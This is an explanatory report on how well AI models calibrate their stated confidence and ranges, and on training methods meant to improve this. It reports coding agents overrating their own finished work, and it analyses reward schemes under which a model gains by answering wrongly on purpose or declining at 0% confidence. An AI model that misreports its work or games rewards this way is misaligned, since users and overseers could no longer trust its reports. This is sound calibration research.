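If forecast errors are averaged in minutes, long jobs largely determine the result. A nine-hour forecast for a ten-hour job is off by 60 minutes and a 50-minute forecast for a one-minute job is off by only 49, yet most people would call the first forecast good and the second useless. Errors in minutes are also asymmetric, since a forecast for a ten-minute job can be at most ten minutes too low but any number of minutes too high.

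Taking logarithms removes both problems because equal ratios become equal distances, as in the typical miss. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) apply the Winkler score to logarithms for this reason in *QuantSightBench*, and they note that it remains a proper scoring rule. For the four-minute job, the range 5 to 20 scores ln 4 + 20 × ln 1.25 = 5.85, and the range 2 to 30 scores ln 15 = 2.71. The relative gap between the scores is much larger than in minutes, and it would be the same if all the times were in hours.

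Error ratios also show how wide a calibrated range for an agent's runtime must be. Fable 5.1's forecasts in AgentTime were typically off by a factor of 2.6. If such errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with no bias toward overestimates or underestimates, a 90% range must extend by a factor of about seven in each direction. For a 15-minute forecast, the range would run from about 2 minutes to 1 hour 45 minutes.

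A ratio is a fair way to judge a forecaster but a poor way to judge the consequences of an error. Being wrong by a factor of two makes no difference to a user on a one-minute job, but on a longer one they may lose a working day.

### FermiEval

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested the ranges models give on a question set called FermiEval. Fermi questions, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, call for a rough estimate of something nobody is likely to have looked up. The 1,000 questions come from Science Olympiad, a school competition. Examples include how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (the reference answer is 10¹³) and how many pounds of ants there are on Earth (10¹¹). Every answer is a whole power of ten. The researchers used half of the questions to fit corrections and the other half for testing.

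Epstein and colleagues asked the models for ranges at confidence levels of 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%. The models had to give each range as two whole numbers, L and U, meaning 10^L to 10^U. They mainly tested small commercial models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model), but also tested three open ones (Qwen2.5-32B, OpenHermes-2.5 and TinyLlama).

On average, the commercial models' 99% ranges contained the reference answer about 65% of the time. All of the models were overconfident, and asking for a higher confidence level hardly helped. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The requested level apparently had almost no effect on how wide the model made its ranges.

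Some of the misses may be due to the reference answers, which are rough estimates too. Reasonable estimates of the weight of the world's ants, for example, can differ by a factor of ten. But this can hardly explain why coverage stayed flat as the requested confidence level rose.

Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that a model has a sensible distribution over possible answers but bases each reply on only part of it, as if that part were the whole. They call this the perception tunnel. If the part holds 65% of the probability, coverage can never rise much above 65%. They prove that, if the hypothesis is right, asking many times and combining the lower and upper ends can recover the full range. A simpler explanation that would also fit flat coverage is that models have learned a usual width for ranges and use it at every confidence level.

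GPT-4o mini's token probabilities support the idea that the model had more information than its stated ranges showed. Epstein and colleagues built new ranges from the probability the model gave each possible exponent. These contained the answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the three lower levels. They were still too narrow at the 99% level, and at the 90% level they scored worse than the stated ranges because the penalty for their extra width outweighed the benefit of fewer misses.

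### Conformal correction, step by step

Conformal prediction corrects ranges from the outside, without changing the model. It needs questions with known answers and works like this:

1. Ask the model for its range on each of n such questions.
2. For each one, calculate s = max(L − y, y − U), where y is the true answer. If y lies outside the range, s is the distance by which the range missed. If y lies inside, s is zero or negative.
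3. Sort the values of s from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 500 questions and a 99% target, this is the 496th. Call it q.
4. For every new question, move both ends of the model's range outward by q.

If q is 2, a range from 10³ to 10⁵ becomes a range from 10 to 10⁷. The method works because a new question's s is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values, so the chance that it exceeds q is at most α. This holds however bad the model's original ranges were.

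In FermiEval, the corrected ranges came close to their target at every confidence level. Although the ranges were wider, their Winkler score (calculated on the exponents, where lower is better) fell by an average of 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%.

The guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the ones used to compute the correction. A log of an agent's small repairs would not support ranges for large rewrites, and a new model or a faster service would require a new log. The formula also requires at least 9 log entries for 90% ranges and 99 for 99% ranges. For a 90% range with nine entries, q is the largest miss in the log.

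The correction also adds the same margin to every range. On average, the ranges then contain the true value as often as they should, but the agent can't use the margin to tell which of two repairs is riskier. A range widened by conformal correction is grounded in the sense that it reflects past errors, even if the model's original guess was not grounded.

### Ranges from newer models

The models FermiEval tested were small and are now old, but larger ones have the same fault. In April 2026 Qin and Andriushchenko gave 11 models 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the year's silver supply shortfall. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before giving a 90% range. No model's ranges contained the correct answer 90% of the time.

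| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.5% |

Unlike GPT-4o mini, the three models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at several confidence levels widened their ranges when asked for higher confidence, though not enough. All the models also tended to give wider ranges where their estimates were further off. Coverage was worst for large quantities. It was above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was over 100,000.

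It helps to name a confidence level when asking a model for a range. When the prompt left it out, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Opus 4.6.

The evidence on whether longer reasoning improves coverage is mixed. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at its lowest reasoning setting to 73% at its highest, but GPT-5.1 did slightly worse at its highest setting than at its middle one. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no significant effect on coverage when it pooled several models. All the models gave 95% ranges that missed the true value far too often, and conformal correction again brought most models' coverage close to 95%.

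Agents that calculate their ranges from data have the same problem. Leban and colleagues tested 12 agents that could write and run code, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. As part of the test, the agents estimated the size of an effect and gave a 95% range. In both of the study's exams, the ranges contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In about three quarters of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the range was too narrow.

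These ranges were overconfident even though they were grounded in a calculation on real records. A formula for uncertainty counts only the sources of error that someone put into it. In many of these tasks, key variables could be observed only through noisy measurements, and an agent that treats such measurements as exact will get a range that is too narrow. Astra was the best of the 12 at recognising when a question could not be answered from the data, but ranges were its weakest point.

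### Stated confidence in 2026

Developers publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine recent technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reports calibration. OpenAI published calibration results for GPT-4 in 2023 but did not continue the practice in later releases. Most available figures therefore come from outside researchers, who use different tasks and measures.

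ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. The questions cover spatial puzzles, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, which is what a model would score by guessing at random and always stating 25%.

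A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the best models match or exceed this person, but the comparison favors the models because the score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had stated that percentage as their confidence in every answer, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Varying their confidence between questions improved Gemini's score by 0.04 and the volunteer's by 0.10. The volunteer was therefore much better at telling which answers to trust, though one person in one sitting is a small sample.

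In other tests, some of the newest models were close to calibrated. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared 19 language models on labelling texts. The median ECE was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Sonnet 5. The other 16 models were all above 0.157.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports calibration and resolution separately. Most models available in June 2026 were overconfident. The worst, Llama 4 Maverick, stated an average confidence of 87.5% and was right 58.3% of the time. For the leading models in July, the gap between average confidence and accuracy was nearly zero, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it was 0.1 percentage points. Resolution, which is how much more confident a model is when it is right than when it is wrong, had improved less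 and was at most 12.4 points for the July models. Users could therefore trust these models' average confidence, but the confidence stated for a particular portrait was only a weak sign of whether the answer was right.

On questions about four decades of satellite images, *EarthRecord* (2026) found errors in both directions:

| Model | Runs with at least 90% confidence | Share of those that were right | AUROC |
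|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 84.9% | 0.67 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.6% | 97.6% | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.4% | 98.9% | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.8% | 100% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 100% | 0.79 |

Opus 5.5 stated an average confidence of only 72% on the answers it got right. It separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as Astra did, but a confidence threshold that suits one model can be useless for another. A user who accepted only answers at 90% or more would keep almost half of Astra's and discard nearly all of Opus's.

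A similar pattern appears when models have to name the person who wrote an anonymous text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of 25% or more, so even a low percentage from Fable deserves attention on this task.

Other tests still show clear overconfidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that look up information to answer questions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more, whereas Fable 5 spread its percentages more widely. Across the models tested, answers in this top band were right far less often than the percentages implied. Yet Sol was almost exactly calibrated on portraits, so calibration seems to depend on both the model and the kind of task. A good score on trivia questions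 therefore doesn't show that an agent's "90% sure" is reliable when it is about a bug.

### Agents' judgements of their own work

Coding agents are poor at predicting whether they will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated their probability of success before and after the work. GPT-5.2 Codex completed 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 27% and Gemini 3 Pro completed 22%, and all three overestimated their chances. They still did so when they reviewed the finished code, even in an adversarial version of the review. In one example, the estimate is 72% before the agent has written any code and rises to 78% midway because the agent "has correctly diagnosed the problem". A correct diagnosis justifies more confidence, but it doesn't establish that the repair will pass the tests.

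Agents can also grade a finished job on a scale. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's studies on ProgramBench, the true grade was the share of hidden tests that the rebuilt program passed. This averaged 65% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 61% for GPT-5.5. The agents' ratings averaged about 20 points too high and were only weakly related to how well each program worked. Subtracting 20 points would have corrected the average, but it would not have helped a user decide which programs to check.

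In a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol again rated its own programs too high, giving scores in the mid-90s to some that failed more than half their tests. Claude Opus 5 usually rated its own programs more than ten points too low. It gave 86 to two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

These results are weak evidence that Opus 5 has learned to be modest about its work. Its programs passed 96.8% of the tests on average, so it could overrate itself by only about three points on average but could underrate itself by far more. When it failed badly, at rebuilding PHP, it overrated itself by more than 50 points. The models were also asked for their scores in different ways. The older agents had to add a score at the end of the job, based on their own sense of effort, whereas Opus 5 and Sol received a separate message afterwards asking how well they had done. Such a message may suggest that something is wrong,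 but it can't fully explain Opus 5's modesty, because Sol got the same message and still overrated its work.

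## How does calibration training work?

Calibration training has a model answer questions with known answers and state its confidence in each one. It then adjusts the model so that its stated confidence is closer to the share of its answers that are correct. In small open models, this has greatly reduced overconfidence on the kinds of question used in training, but has reduced it less on other kinds. Results conflict on whether the training lowers accuracy.

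### Early work

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had models judge an answer as "true" or "false" and used the probability they assigned to "true" as the confidence (described in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). The same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state how likely its answer was to be right, using its success rate on similar questions as the target.

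*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes such targets for being the same for every question in a group, even when the questions differ in difficulty. Another method, SaySelf, set a separate target for each question by sampling 100 answers to it, which meant nine million answers for 90,000 questions.

### Training on the confidence tokens

ConfTuner, the method that Li and colleagues propose, needs no confidence targets, only a check of whether each answer was right. The model answers a question and then writes its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Just before it writes the number, it has a probability for each of the 101 possibilities, and the training program uses all of them:

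loss = Σ w_i (y − i/100)²

where w_i is the probability of writing the number i, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training adjusts the model to lower this loss.

Suppose a model has given a wrong answer and has a 0.9 probability of writing "90" as its confidence and a 0.1 probability of writing "30". The loss is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.738, and shifting all the probability to "30" would lower it to 0.09. If the answer had been right, the same shift would have raised the loss from 0.058 to 0.49.

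These opposing adjustments balance at the true success rate. The loss is the Brier score averaged over the numbers the model might write, so it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. A model that gets two thirds of questions of a given kind right should learn to write "67" for them, although no training example contains 67 as a target.

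Li and colleagues trained three open models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They tested the models on HotpotQA and four other sets, including arithmetic, trivia and common misconceptions. The table gives calibration error (ECE, lower is better) and AUROC (higher is better), averaged over all five sets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
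|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The gains were uneven. On HotpotQA, Llama's ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04, but Qwen's fell only from 0.63 to 0.42, so Qwen remained badly calibrated even on the kind of question it had trained on. Qwen's ECE did not change on arithmetic.

The training used 2,000 questions and took four minutes on four data-centre graphics cards, compared with two hours for SaySelf. The improvement also extended to confidence expressed in words. When Li and colleagues asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a percentage, the trained Llama had an average AUROC of 0.65, against 0.57 for the original.

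They also trained Llama to rate answers from GPT-4o, whose internal settings outsiders can't adjust. Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own. A small model can therefore rate a larger model's answers with better calibration than the larger model can, though Llama was only slightly better than GPT-4o at separating GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones.

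### A reward for being right and for stating the right percentage

ConfTuner adjusts the stated confidence but does not aim to improve the answers. Damani and colleagues train both at once with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

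y − (q − y)²

or one point for a right answer, minus the squared error of the confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

With a right-or-wrong reward, all three would earn 0.70 on average, so training would have no reason to prefer one percentage to another.

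If a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, its average reward under RLCR is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, the reward is highest when the model states the true probability, q = p. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model does best by also choosing the answer most likely to be right.

### Why the penalty must be bounded

Without the point for a right answer, a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers to every question and stating a confidence of 0%. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with a calibration penalty alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

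Even with the added point for a right answer, a model can score better by answering wrongly on purpose if the penalty can grow too large. Suppose the penalty is logarithmic, so that an answer given with confidence q scores 1 + ln q if it is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. An answer that is sure to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, scores ln 1 = 0. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with an honest confidence of 50%, scores an average of 0.5 × (1 + ln 0.5) + 0.5 × ln 0.5, or about −0.19. The deliberately wrong answer scores better whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

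To rule this out, a better chance of being right must never lower the average reward. Let S₁ be the penalty for a right answer and S₀ the penalty for a wrong one, both at a stated confidence of p. As the chance of being right rises, the average reward changes at a rate of 1 − (S₁ − S₀), so S₁ − S₀ must not exceed 1, the reward for a right answer. For squared error, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1. For the logarithmic penalty, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed reward for a right answer can always outweigh it.

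Tan and colleagues tested what happens when a reward breaks this condition. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with some passages missing.

| Reward during training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Squared penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

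With the last two rewards, the model lost the largest share of its right answers on hard questions, where a deliberate error increases the reward most. It sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A logarithmic penalty scaled down to about a fifth of its size did not cause these problems.

The calculation shows when deliberate errors would earn a higher reward, but not whether a model will learn to make them. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, they reduced it by at most six percentage points, even though the model solved only a third of the hardest problems in that set.

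Tan and colleagues also show that sound rewards of this kind are closely related to the stated penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. RLCR's reward, for example, is exactly the average score on a test where an examiner draws a threshold t at random after the model states its confidence. The answer counts only if the confidence is above t, and a wrong answer then loses t/(1 − t) points. The threshold is drawn with density 2(1 − t), so low thresholds are more likely than high ones.

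If all thresholds are equally likely, an answer with stated confidence q receives an average reward of q if it is right and q + ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. This reward penalizes overstatement more than understatement. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.13 points and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05, while under RLCR either lowers it by 0.04. A developer who considers overconfidence worse than underconfidence could choose such a reward. In the experiments, rewards that penalized overstatement more generally produced less overconfident models. However, the equal-threshold reward also cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, although it gives no incentive for deliberate errors.

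### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and, in a separate experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed none, one or both of the passages needed for the answer from each HotpotQA question, so that the training data would include questions the model couldn't answer reliably. They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. They also compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning plus a classifier, a second copy of the original model trained to estimate whether the first one's answers were right.

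| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | ECE | Accuracy, other kinds | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HotpotQA* | | | | |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| *Mathematics* | | | | |
| None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Ordinary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
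| Ordinary, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA questions, the kind used in training, but lowered accuracy by about one point. On other kinds of question, it roughly halved the error compared with ordinary training. The remaining error still averaged more than 20 percentage points, so a user who relied on a stated 90% would often be misled.

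RLCR improved how accurate the model's stated percentages were on average more than how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA its AUROC, which measures this separation, was 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 that Damani and colleagues got from the token probabilities of the ordinarily trained model's answers. On mathematics it was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the classifier.

Damani and colleagues raised it to 0.78 by first showing the model 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty. But the model's accuracy on other kinds of questions then fell to 43.8%, below that of the untrained model. The researchers suspect the examples made the model forget other skills.

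### Does calibration training lower accuracy?

RLCR's reward is highest for a model that is both accurate and calibrated, but training may not find such a model. Several later studies used RLCR as a baseline, including *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. Their results for accuracy in mathematics differ.

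| Study | Model | Ordinary training | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% |

The change ranges from a gain of one point to a loss of about two and a half for the Qwen models, and the one large loss is on Llama. Some of the disagreement may come from the tests. Lee and Lee trained the same Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of problems as Damani and colleagues, but their tests included competition papers with only a few dozen problems each. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than a baseline, which could make RLCR look worse in other people's studies.

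Ma and colleagues suggest that a loss could occur because, when one reward covers both accuracy and calibration, the adjustments that would improve one can conflict with those that would improve the other. Their method, DCPO, therefore scores the answer and the confidence separately. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, DCPO reached 72.2% accuracy on mathematics, higher than ordinary training, but its ECE was 0.22, compared with 0.16 for RLCR.

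DCPO's scoring of confidence may be part of the cause. Its target for each answer is a weighted average of the model's success rate on the question and whether that answer was right, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time and the two parts are weighted equally. The target is then 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. The average penalty is 0.15 if the model always states 85% and 0.21 if it always states 70%, so the reward favours overstatement. Tan and colleagues likewise note that DCPO's reward is not a proper scoring rule.

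Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, keeps RLCR's reward but has the model state a second confidence while it reasons. It deducts points from right answers when the two confidences differ, and from wrong answers when the confidence stated during reasoning is high. On Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR had lost in mathematics (56.5%) and lowered the ECE from 0.22 to 0.18 in mathematics and from 0.20 to 0.16 on other kinds of question. On Llama, it recovered less than two thirds of the lost accuracy.

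These deductions also change which stated confidence earns the highest average reward. If both carry the same weight as RLCR's own penalty, the best stated confidence for an answer with a 70% chance of being right is about 58%. RL-ARC therefore pushes the model towards caution, which helps on unfamiliar questions because models are still overconfident there. The results with only one of the deductions fit this explanation. The ECE on other kinds of question was 0.15 with only the deduction for wrong answers, and 0.21, no better than RLCR, with only the deduction for right answers. This caution could also make a model underconfident on questions it handles well.

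### Why confidence collapses to a few values

Models that state their confidence as a percentage tend to use only a few values, such as 90% and 95%. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from three open models before any calibration training, and fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%.

Reinforcement learning has difficulty changing this because a model learns only from the replies it produces. For each possible confidence value, the strength of the adjustment is

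π × (u − J)

where π is how often the model states that value, u is the average reward for it, and J is the average reward over all the values the model states. Suppose a model gets a certain question right 30% of the time, states 95% in 99 of 100 replies and states 30% in the other one. The 30% reply earns much more, but the adjustment in its favour is only 0.004. If the model had stated each value half the time, it would have been 0.106, about 25 times as large.

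When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell, but it still used few distinct confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Using so few values limits what training achieves, but the trained model's average AUROC on mathematics was still 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original.

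Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The original model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for a right answer is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100%. For a wrong answer, it is halfway between the success rate and 0%. If the model solved a question in 20 of 50 attempts, right answers get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%, so the average target over all 50 attempts is 40%, the model's actual success rate. Wang and colleagues then select the same number of examples for each target value so that the model practises the whole range. They train it to imitate the reasoning only in right answers.

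| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC | ECE, other kinds | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR alone | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT also improved the results of four other reinforcement learning methods without lowering average accuracy. On its own, though, it made the model worse at separating right from wrong answers on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The supervised examples seem to teach the model to use a wider range of percentages, and reinforcement learning then teaches it where to use them.

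*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* avoids the problem by calculating confidence from token probabilities instead of having the model write a percentage. Its method, CREDO, reserves one token for high confidence and one for low, and divides the probability of the first by the sum of both. This gives a continuous value that training can adjust directly, much as ConfTuner uses all the probabilities instead of one sampled number.

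The finer scale helps a user who wants to accept only the more reliable answers. In mathematics, the user could choose among 372 cutoffs with CREDO and 15 with RLCR. Among the most confident half of the mathematics answers, 98.6% were right with CREDO and 95.2% with RLCR. For programming tasks, the shares were 88.5% and 80.9%. The drawback is that the confidence never appears in the model's text, so the software has to read the probabilities and display the result.

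### Confidence that fits the answer

In RLCR the model outputs its confidence after its answer, so the number may be fitted to whatever answer came before it. Damani and colleagues found a sign of this when they sampled several replies to the same question and added up the average confidence for each different answer. The total should not exceed 100%, because only one answer can be right. If a model gives 80% for one answer and, in another reply, 80% for a different one, the total is 160%.

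The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA, a dataset used in RLCR training. On other datasets they were often higher, though not as high as after ordinary training. The confidence of a model trained with RLCR therefore reflects the question as well as the answer on the kind of questions it was trained on, but less reliably on others.

Consistency is not a good test of whether a model's stated confidence has a basis. When Damani and colleagues kept an answer fixed and had the model write its analysis again, the stated confidence usually changed little. A model with well-founded confidence would produce this result, but so would a model that habitually states 90%.

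It is also unclear how much the written analysis contributes. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip it, the ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, a model trained without such an analysis was about as well calibrated as one trained with it, but less accurate. The two results need not conflict, because the RLCR model was trained with the analysis and then tested without it. In either case, the reward mattered much more than the analysis. Asking an ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

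A model that states its confidence before it reasons can't adjust that confidence to fit its answer. *CALIBER* (2026) trains the model to give one estimate before the reasoning and one after it. In the initial setup, the early estimates collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered, because their target was the same for every reply to a question, which gave them only a weak training signal. Adding an initial stage that trained only the early estimate solved this.

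One could test directly for fitted confidence by replacing the model's answer with a plausible wrong one and having the model continue from there. If the stated confidence hardly fell, that confidence would depend little on whether the answer was right.

### Several answers with a confidence for each

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* extends RLCR by having the model give three different answers in one reply, with a confidence for each. Its reward is one point for each correct answer, minus the average squared error of the three confidences. In an example from a medical dataset, the trained model lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%.

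| Dataset | Accuracy of first answer, single-answer RLCR | Three-answer RLCR | ECE of first answer, single-answer RLCR | Three-answer RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 55% | 43% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Programming | 27% | 48% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA with missing passages | 17% | 19% | 0.13 | 0.31 |

On the medical cases, the three-answer model found more correct diagnoses per case than three separate replies from the single-answer model (0.77 compared with 0.65), using about a third as much text. Its first answer was right less often, however, so the model would suit a doctor who wants a list of possibilities but not someone who reads only the first line.

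Calibration was worse on HotpotQA because the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, as if one of the answers had to be right. The right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time on these questions, so the total should usually have been far lower. The reward penalised this error, but reinforcement learning did not correct it, probably because the model rarely produced lower totals during training.

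### Rewards for "I don't know"

A model can also learn to decline when it is unsure. This is simpler for the reader than a percentage, but the developer must decide how sure the model has to be before it answers. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (*Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, 2026) gave two small models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a reward r for "I don't know". Under this scheme, answering scores higher on average than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. The table shows the results on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

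| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The arithmetic of the rewards largely explains the results. Each question had four options, so a random guess had a 25% chance of being right, and neither model declined when the reward for declining was −0.5. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right. If it couldn't tell which ones, its best policy at the two highest rewards would have been to decline every question, and it did decline every question at 0.3.

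Qwen was better at choosing which questions to answer. At a reward of 0.3, it was right on 82% of the questions it answered, compared with 67.5% of all questions before training. But it declined many questions it could have answered correctly. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Granite did not learn to decline open-ended mathematics problems from the reward alone. Before training, it had almost never written "I don't know", so it had almost no such replies to learn from. Rarely stated percentages stay rare for the same reason. Jha and colleagues then added a stage before reinforcement learning, in which they trained Granite on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After both stages, it declined 39% of the problems and answered 35% correctly and 26% incorrectly.

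They count this as a success because the original model got 46% of problems right and 54% wrong. However, reinforcement learning without the added examples did better, with 66% right, 34% wrong and none declined. With −0.5 points for declining, the model trained this way averages 0.32 points per problem, and the one that learned to decline averages −0.11. Teaching Granite to decline led to 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 problems, but also 31 fewer right ones.

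## Does calibration training fix ungrounded numbers such as time estimates?

Calibration training only partly fixes ungrounded numbers. It can teach a model to state its uncertainty accurately, but it can't supply a missing measurement. An agent with no record of earlier jobs can learn to give time ranges that contain the true value nine times out of ten, but they may be too wide to plan with. In the closest direct test so far, a small model learned to judge fairly reliably whether it could finish a puzzle within its budget, but its ranges for the resources it still needed missed the true value more than half the time.

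### A calibrated range without information

Suppose 90% of an agent's bug repairs take between 1 and 120 minutes, with 5% shorter and 5% longer, and the agent can't tell in advance which repairs will be quick. Its calibrated 90% range is then 1 to 120 minutes for every repair, and any much narrower range would be wrong too often.

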